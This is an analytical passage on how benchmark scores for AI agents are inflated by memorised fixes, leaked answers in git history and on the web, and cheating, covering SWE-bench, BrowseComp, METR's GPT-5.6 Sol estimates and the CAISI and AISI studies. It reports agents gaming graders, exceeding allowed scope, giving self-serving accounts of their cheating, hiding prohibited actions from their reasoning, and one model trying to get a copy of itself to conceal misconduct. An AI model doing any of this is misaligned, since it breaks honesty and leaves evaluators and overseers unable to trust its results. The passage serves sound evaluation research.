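Models have learned a lot about the projects in SWE-bench Verified. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that they identified the file that needed changing up to 76 percent of the time from the issue description alone.

To measure how much this familiarity helps, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects. They renamed files and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and reordered the code. They also reworded the descriptions and rewrote some of the code near each bug without changing what it did.

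| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of exposure. For the other three models, changing the names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered them by at most 2.

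Part of the drop may have nothing to do with exposure, because the new names, such as "ledger" for a database query, could make the code harder to understand. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and it solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. If the disguise had reduced its successes by a quarter, as it did on Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15, a difference that could easily disappear by chance.

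The experiment also measures familiarity with a project, not with the answers. An engineer who had worked on Django for years would probably be slower too if somebody renamed everything.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) instead removed the problems whose fixes a model had probably seen. They identified these by checking whether the model could complete distinctive pieces of a project's code, and whether the fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. Only 149 to 174 of the 500 problems remained, depending on the model. The success rates of the ten best systems fell by 5.2 to 11.8 percent of their original values.

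Scores fell partly because the remaining problems were harder. Problems that take a skilled person one to four hours made up 14 percent of the 174-problem set, compared with 8 percent of the full benchmark. The top system's success rate fell from 78.8 to 74.7 percent. If it had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3 percent, so the harder mix explains more than half the fall. For the system with the largest fall, from 70.4 to 62.1 percent, the mix explains a little over a third.

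Wu and colleagues also found that the effect shrank from 42.5 percent for a 2023 model to 5.2 percent for a 2025 model. Newer models may have seen just as many of the fixes but need them less.

Developers have also run their own checks for memorisation. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 was just as large after the company excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation, but criticises Anthropic for not identifying those problems. The check supports the claim that the newer model is better, but it doesn't show how much memorisation inflated either score.

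### Fixes left in the version history

In 2025 developers discovered that models could also find the answers during the test. Programmers use a system called Git to record every change to a project. The test environment was supposed to include only the project as it was before the fix, but it also contained records of later changes. An agent could read the solution by running an ordinary Git command. Developers normally look through a project's past changes to track down a bug, but someone fixing the bug at the time would not have had the later records.

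The SWE-bench team said that this had affected only a small fraction of runs, mostly by recent models. This was a rough impression, based on a quick search, because the team could not check old runs automatically. The team removed the later history from the test environments, with follow-up work in early 2026. The research group Epoch AI deletes the later history in its own version of the test and also blocks network access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI still labels the benchmark "Flawed".

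Related benchmarks had the same leak. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the repair had covered Python projects but not the other languages in SWE-bench Multilingual. Removing the later history from those projects lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points, and none of the eight models tested scored higher after the removal. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the later history from SWE-bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5 to 50.6 percent and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points, while several other models' scores hardly changed. When the history was available, Opus 4.6 opened the gold patch in 4.67 percent of problems and GPT-5.4 in 5.33 percent.

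Models found even more answers on the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding company Cursor, Jain had an AI model review 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that Claude found the fix on the web in 57 percent of the transcripts and in the version history in 9 percent. It also judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

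Opus could apparently have solved about three quarters of those problems without looking up the fix. The retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of its 87.1 percent score, but the score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0 percent, when Jain blocked both the history and the web. Dan and colleagues found something similar. A leading model had copied the published solution word for word on 351 problems it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when they blocked GitHub. Evaluators have to rerun the problems to find out how many answers a model needed to copy, because the transcripts only show which ones it did copy.

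The drops vary greatly between studies. In Jain's test, Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on Pro, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found a loss of nearly 7 points. Jain notes that models looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor sells coding tools and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. But the largest drop in its study, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, was for its own model, Composer 2.5.

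Blocking one shortcut can lead agents to try another. When Dan and colleagues cut off network access, some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one outside their submitted patch. These solutions passed when the researchers graded them in the agent's own environment but failed in a clean copy of that environment.

### Does the gap between Verified and Pro measure leakage?

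*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer benchmark. At the time, the best model solved 43.6 percent of its public problems, while the best scores on Verified were around 75 percent. People often treat this gap of about 30 points as a measure of how much leaked answers had inflated scores on Verified.

Pro, however, was designed to be harder than Verified, whereas the school mathematics tests GSM8K and GSM1k were meant to be equally hard. Pro's reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, while 161 of the 500 problems in Verified need changes to only one or two lines. Pro includes projects in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python. A model that had seen neither benchmark would therefore probably do worse on Pro.

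OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of Pro's 731 public problems are broken too. An automated review supervised by a researcher found 200 broken problems, and human reviewers found 249. The gap with Verified looks larger when tests reject correct solutions and smaller when they accept incomplete ones. OpenAI had recommended Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation after this audit.

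SWE-bench Pro also had leaked answers. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with licences that restrict commercial reuse, hoping companies would leave them out of their training data. When OpenAI ran its probe on Pro, it found exposure less often than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. But the choice of projects did nothing to stop models from looking up the answers during the test.

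The gap has since closed. OpenAI reports that the best scores on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 problems, blocked access to the web and deleted the later history. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 problems that remained. Models can therefore score very highly without looking anything up. However, the fixes were public before these models came out, and Dan and colleagues do not rule out that some models had memorised them.

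Pro has two private sets, but neither gives a clear measure of exposure. One contains 858 problems that Deng and colleagues selected in the same way as the public ones but never released. A higher score on the public set than on this one would suggest that models had learned from the published benchmark. It would not show whether models remembered the projects themselves, because the code behind the private problems is public too. The other set has 276 problems from the private code of start-up companies, which models are much less likely to have seen. GPT-5 solved 15.7 percent of these and 41.8 percent of the public ones, but the difference may be because the companies' code is harder to work with.

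## BrowseComp: answers found while the test was running

Evaluators can cut off a coding agent's web access because a programmer can fix most bugs without it. A web research test is meant to measure search skill, so evaluators have to leave the web open, including any pages where people have posted the answers.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a well-known test of this kind. A typical question gives several obscure clues and asks for the person, place or work that fits them all. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the people who wrote its 1,266 questions made the answers hard to find but short and easy to check. They also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent could not solve them.

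OpenAI scrambled the published questions and answers, which kept them out of ordinary search results. But researchers print example questions in papers, upload unscrambled copies of the test, and publish logs of earlier models attempting it. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su et al., 2026) found models reading answers in all of these places, and in a public discussion about whether one official answer was misspelt.

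### What Claude Opus 4.6 did

In March 2026 Anthropic rechecked its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 with a better method of detecting leaks. The new check flagged 11 answers from the multi-agent set-up, where one agent hands out research tasks to others. In two of these cases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Opus inferred that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the protected answers. The other nine leaks presumably came from ordinary searches that happened to turn up an answer.

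Opus began with legitimate research. In one of the two cases, it processed about 30 million tokens and searched in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it considered whether such an oddly specific question might come from an AI test. It then went through the tests it knew of, checking 122 questions from one before ruling it out. Once it had the answers, it confirmed one with a normal web search and submitted the other directly.

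Opus tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed, for reasons such as a website requiring a login. In four cases it spent so much effort looking for the test that it never gave a usable answer. Recognising the test therefore gained Opus at most two correct answers and may have lost it up to four, although it might have failed those questions anyway.

Anthropic does not consider this a safety failure, because it had not restricted how the model could search. Copying the answers still counts as illicit information access.

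flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects to the claim that Opus "decrypted" the answers. The blog points out that the key was in the same public file as the scrambled answers, and that the code for unscrambling them was public too. Real access controls, such as logins, did stop some of the attempts. The objection is fair, and the episode is poor evidence that Opus can break codes. It is better evidence that a model can work out which test it is taking from an unlabelled question.

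Other models have also recognised test questions. In some of the runs Pang and colleagues examined, a model wrote that its question probably came from a dataset, then searched for the exact wording. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes Opus was the first documented model to work backwards in this way without knowing beforehand which test it was taking. A model that has recognised a test can look for the answers on purpose and keep trying when one page is unavailable, whereas accidental leaks depend on what a search happens to return.

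### Having access and needing it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the corrected scores:

| Set-up | Flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Multi-agent | 11 | Re-ran the questions with the leaks removed; 8 were still right | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by three questions out of 1,266. In the single-agent set-up, Anthropic in effect assumed that Opus would have failed all three questions without the leaks. In the multi-agent set-up, it instead checked by blocking the leaked sources and asking the 11 questions again. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to 85.94 percent, penalising Opus for eight questions it could answer without the leaks.

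The re-run shows whether the model needed the answer or only had access to it. The re-runs of SWE-bench Pro and Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans made the same distinction. Occasionally the transcript alone is enough to tell. In one run that Pang and colleagues describe, the model had found the answer in independent sources before it came across a copy of the test.

The two corrected scores are not quite comparable. If Opus had also kept 8 in 11 of its flagged single-agent answers, it would have kept about two of the three and scored about 83.9 percent. The difference is small next to the 2.8-point gap between the set-ups, but it could change which one scores higher in a closer comparison. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent result, so its scores for smaller search budgets may still include leaked answers.

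One re-run per question gives a fair estimate of the overall score but is less reliable for individual questions, because Opus may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. At its usual success rate, it would fail one or two of 11 questions on average, so some of the three failures may have been bad luck. Running each question several times would make that clearer.

Evaluators also have to remove the leak before the re-run, or discarding contaminated attempts may inflate the score. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of finding bugs in distributed computer systems, discards attempts in which the agent looked for the published fix, and repeats them until every bug has three clean attempts. If an agent solved a bug honestly half the time and looked up the fix whenever it got stuck, discarding the attempts with lookups would give it a perfect score. *DistDebug-Bench* reduced this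 risk by also deleting the later fixes and disguising the names that agents had used to search for them.

### How much leaks raise scores

Pang and colleagues measured leaks on BrowseComp for five other models. They counted a leak when a model searched for or opened material related to the test and a second model judged that what the first had found closely matched the question. They then compared scores with and without measures to block such material.

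| Model | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs | The same, with leaks blocked | Overall score | The same, with leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

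Agents-A1 lost about half its correct answers on the affected questions, while Apodex-mini lost hardly any. BigBang-V1 encountered leaks more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but blocking them lowered the two models' scores by about the same amount. The number of leaks is therefore a poor measure of how much they raised a score.

Blocking the leaks also moved Agents-A1 from above to below the researchers' own model, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6 percent. Because their own model was in the ranking, the researchers had an interest in finding leaks in rival systems, but they have released their blocking software so that others can check their work.

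The gap between how many answers an AI system came across and how many it needed was even larger on a medical test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For 60 of them, it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. But it scored 99 percent with web search and 97 percent without, so it could have needed only a few of those answers.

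The same study reports that leaks inflated another agent's score by up to 4 percent on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. This figure appears to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions with its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no sign of test material, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most about 2 points.

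Wang and colleagues also found that finding a page related to a test did not reliably help the agent. On two of the six tests, the agent did worse on questions where such a page appeared in its search results than on the rest. Agents may search longer when a question is hard, which would give them more chances to find copies of the test.

An earlier study, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by comparing results on the same questions with and without the suspected source. It tested three agents from the search company Perplexity. On about 3.4 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Across the three tests in the study, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent when the researchers blocked the site. That would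 lower the score on the whole exam by about half a point, which matters only when models are nearly level.

Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face in that study, possibly because their search tools could not read its dataset pages. That protection was accidental, and better tools would remove it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) soon reported agents looking up official answers on Hugging Face.

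Agents have found answers to hacking tests too. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GPT-5 used solutions from the web three times on a set of 40 hacking challenges, and o3 did so once. None of the older or weaker models in the comparison did. The counts are small, and CAISI ran some models more often than others, so this is only weak evidence that stronger agents find more leaks.

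The number of agents may also matter. Opus had 11 leaked answers with multiple agents and three with a single agent, perhaps because more agents make more searches. But if both set-ups were equally prone to leaks, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

### Why blocking known pages is not enough

A blocklist covers only leaks that somebody has already found. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked web addresses matching any of 27 patterns, which ranged from whole websites to a single forum thread. It also had another model review every transcript, and people checked the runs it flagged. A later, improved check still found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent.

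Han and colleagues describe how other protections can fail. Test owners can require people to register before downloading a test, but anyone who has registered can upload an open copy. Some people had also removed the canary string from their copies, though the string would not stop a search agent from opening the file.

Reviewing transcripts catches some of what a blocklist misses. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers blocked the pages they knew about, then had an AI model audit all 60 runs in case their list was incomplete. Such audits also miss some leaks. On one medical test, Wang and colleagues' AI detector found 83 percent of the leaks that human reviewers had identified.

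As in the forecasting tests, blocking more pages may remove legitimate evidence and so exaggerate how much a model needed the leaks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested an extreme case. Without searching, six models answered an average of 26.1 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The average fell to 6.2 percent when the models could search a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. Fruitless searches apparently led the models away from answers they would otherwise have given.

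A web filter cannot remove what a model already knows. In the same experiment, the best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5 percent of the questions without any tools. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28 percent from memory. These models may have seen the answers in training, or they may know enough to guess well and use the web only to confirm the guess. Either way, their BrowseComp scores partly reflect knowledge rather than skill at searching.

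Researchers have tried two ways to avoid these problems. The first, *BrowseComp-Plus* by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so every model searches the same material. Evaluators can check the collection for leaked answers beforehand, but searching it does not test how well a model copes with the live web.

*LiveBrowseComp* still lets models search the live web but uses 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Without searching, every model answered fewer than 2 percent of them. With search, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although the two tests took people about the same effort. Scores probably fell because models could neither remember the answers nor find leaked copies, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The new test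 is available on Hugging Face, so its questions could leak in the same way.

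## GPT-5.6 Sol: a capability estimate that depends on how cheating is scored

Removing leaked answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores by only a quarter of a point. Cheating had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated that Sol could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if the cheating it detected counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

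### How METR estimates a time horizon

These estimates are time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's chance of completing it falls to 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the length of the task. If t is the task's length and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

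$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β (beta) controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With a time horizon of 2 hours and a β of 1, a model would solve 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

A model with a 50 percent success rate may still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

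The estimates are least reliable for long tasks. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which was estimated at about 12 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have been imprecise even if the model had never cheated.

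### Three estimates from the same runs

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol gained illicit access to information in at least two cases. In one, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

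METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about what the model would have done honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would always have failed |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as in its other runs on similar tasks |
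| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | It would always have succeeded |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's abilities.

An invented example shows how the scoring of cheating can change the estimate so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at one-hour tasks and honestly solves 16. It also makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 4 are honest successes, 8 are honest failures and 8 involve cheating. With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates.

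| Treatment of the 8 cheating attempts | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 hours |
| Discard them | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6.3 hours |
| Count them as successes | 12 of 20 (60%) | 50 hours |

In the last row, the model appears to solve even most of the longest tasks. The analyst therefore has to extend the curve far beyond the data to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half. METR's estimate of over 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

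If q is the share of the eight cheating attempts that the model could have solved honestly, its honest success rate on the 16-hour tasks is

$$\frac{4 + 8q}{20}.$$

Counting cheating as failure sets q to 0, and counting it as success sets q to 1. Discarding the cheating attempts sets q to one third, the success rate in the other 12 attempts.

The true value depends on why the model cheats. If it cheats only on tasks it can't solve, q is close to 0, and discarding the cheating attempts makes the model look better than it is. But a model may also cheat on tasks it could have solved. Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three quarters of the SWE-bench Pro problems whose fixes it looked up. If the same share applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, its success rate without cheating would be 50 percent and its time horizon 16 hours, four times the estimate under METR's standard rule.

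That rule is reasonable for estimating how often a model will deliver legitimate work. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model has dangerous abilities, because it may greatly underestimate what the model could do if the shortcuts were unavailable. Another problem is that discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

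To estimate q, METR would have had to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with some BrowseComp questions. METR reports no such rerun in its published summary.

The confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty, because METR calculated each one as if its scoring rule were correct. Switching from the first scoring rule to the last changes Sol's time horizon by a factor of about 24. Other known weaknesses of the method have smaller effects. For example, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

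The estimate also depends on the shape of METR's curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than those that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as the curve assumes. This is some support for using the curve on tasks of several hours, but not for extending it to 270 hours.

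### What else limited the estimate

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

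If Sol also cheated on the other benchmarks, its scores without cheating would be even lower, which would strengthen METR's conclusion. The trend makes a sudden jump in ability unlikely, but it is weaker evidence because an evaluation is supposed to detect such a jump if one happens.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published text. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

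METR's standard rule can also distort rankings, because if two models are equally able, the one that cheats more will have more of its runs marked as failures. This may affect the comparison in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, which describes Sol's 11.3 hours as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would instead give the model that cheats more an unfair advantage.

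### METR's measurements in November 2026

In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time in METR's earlier plot as four months.

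The earlier trend makes the 270-hour estimate look implausible. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 12 hours. If time horizons then doubled every four months, the best models would have reached about 25 hours, less than a tenth of 270, by late June, when METR published its evaluation of Sol. The comparison is rough because the estimate for Opus was itself very uncertain and a new model can beat the trend.

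The update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can't exploit an automatic scorer when people judge its work, but human scoring is slower and depends more on who does it.

METR still combines its own tests with information from developers. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task in which the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

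### How often cheating succeeds

METR's three estimates all depend on finding the cheating in the first place. When CAISI searched its old test records, it counted solution contamination (getting at the answer) separately from grader gaming (exploiting the scoring). Hamin and Edelman give these minimum rates for successful cheating:

| Test | What models did | Type | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
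| Cybench (hacking) | Found solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (hacking) | Crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

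These averages hide large differences between models. According to CAISI, o4-mini was the only model that successfully gamed the grader on SWE-bench Verified, in 5 of its 498 runs. In one run, it disabled a failing check instead of fixing the bug that caused the failure. On CVE-Bench, the cheating was concentrated in a few faulty tasks, where several models found ways around the intended problem. GPT-4o solved one of these tasks by flooding a server with random data until it stopped responding.

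In *Background*, CAISI judges cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure, whether or not the model understood that a shortcut was unacceptable. An innocent misunderstanding can spoil a measurement just as much as deliberate cheating.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench results tried at least once to guess the secret text they were supposed to find by hacking, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't help because the scoring system restores the tests before using them. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how much cheating raised a score.

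### AISI's test of five models

In a July 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat. Models had to hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a secret text called a flag, and nobody prompted them to cheat. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited.

Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The counts below are calculated from the percentages, except for GPT-5.4's.

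| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

The differences among the three GPT models are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's models together cheated in 12.7 percent of runs and Anthropic's in 8.4 percent, a difference that chance would rarely produce if the runs were independent. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and thinks how developers train their models matters more.

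To find cheating, AISI had an AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's actions and any available reasoning. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and checked how many known examples of cheating it missed. AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed other cases, but they are lower bounds only if there were fewer false positives than missed cases. If the monitor wrongly flagged one honest run in 100, four or five of each model's flagged runs would be false positives.

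AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and even when they admitted an action, they often said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks the models may have misunderstood the rules in some of these cases. A truthful model that misunderstood the rules would give the same answer as one making excuses.

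Reading the models' reasoning often did not reveal the prohibited actions. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 percent of cases, because it decides for each action how much reasoning to write, if any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40 percent of cases. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Sometimes the reasoning did reveal the problem, but the model went ahead anyway. For example, Sol once questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action.

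A model's actions can be much clearer evidence. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, so AISI did not need the model to confess or explain its reasoning.

AISI says that people also review the transcripts behind its published capability results and that, as far as it knows, cheating has not inflated those results. The rates in the table are therefore not estimates of the error in its published scores.

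### Answers supplied by the developer's software

A model can also receive illicit information without looking for it. AI agents run inside software that gives them instructions and tools and returns the results of using those tools. Developers who submit an agent to a public leaderboard often write this software themselves, and it can include the test answers.

An auditing system called Meerkat found leading entries on agent leaderboards where the surrounding software had supplied the answer to the model. Meerkat groups similar transcripts, then has an AI agent search the most promising groups for violations that the auditor has described in ordinary language. This can reveal patterns that a reviewer reading one transcript at a time would miss, such as an unexplained hint that recurs across dozens of runs and casts doubt on correct answers that might otherwise look like skill.

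A model that follows such a hint may have done nothing wrong. Asking it whether it cheated would not help, since it could truthfully say that it followed its instructions. The rates from AISI's study would not help either, because they measure how often models choose to cheat, not how often developers give them the answers. Answers may also be exposed by accident. CAISI once found that it had left a Cybench solution in a configuration file that agents could open.

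Reviewers therefore need to see everything the model received, including the instructions that the software added. Evaluators can also run the model in their own software. If the score falls sharply, the developer's software was helping, though it may have provided a useful tool rather than an answer.

### Errors in transcript review

Reviewers can miss cheating, particularly in long records of technical work. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, then has several people review them before it changes any scores. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks.

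CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a similar process. Several AI reviewers read each transcript, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each reviewer rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. A lower threshold would catch more cheating but also flag more honest runs.

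Most of an AI reviewer's flags may be false when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of honest runs. It would flag 8 cheating runs and about 20 honest ones, so about 29 percent of its flags would be right. If 120 runs involved cheating, it would flag 96 of them and about 18 honest ones, so about 84 percent of its flags would be right.

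Some legitimate behavior looks like cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that early versions of its review system deliberately flagged too much, such as any internet search or any solution that differed from the intended one. But models in CAISI's tests mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation, and a strong model may find a legitimate solution that the task's writer never considered. Such false positives would make the most inventive models look less capable than they are.

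Unclear rules cause errors both by failing to forbid cheating and by forbidding reasonable actions. CAISI had not forbidden models from looking up solutions to Cybench challenges. On CVE-Bench, it had told them to use only the material provided, even though it considered downloading the target program's source code reasonable. It has since rewritten the rules to allow this download and to forbid looking up analyses of the flaw. The clearer instructions also reduced false positives, because they gave the reviewing models a statement of what was allowed.

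A few review errors can greatly change a time horizon estimate. In the earlier example, counting all eight cheating attempts as failures gave an estimate of 4 hours. If reviewers had missed half of them and counted those as honest successes, the estimate would have been 8.5 hours. If they had caught all eight but also flagged two of the four honest successes on long tasks, it would have been 2.9 hours. METR's 11.3-hour estimate is not a guaranteed minimum, because undetected cheating may have raised it.

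More capable models may also become better at hiding misconduct. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR says it might worry more if later models show much less misconduct, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

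Newer OpenAI models cheat less in at least one test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited shortcuts in 0.8 percent of scenarios, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra may rarely cheat, or its cheating may be harder to catch. METR says that testing a model before release cannot settle which is true, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

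## Tasks that cannot be passed honestly: ImpossibleBench and ExploitGym

Evaluators can avoid some of this investigation by setting a task that has no honest solution. If a model passes, its score must have come from something other than the skill being tested.

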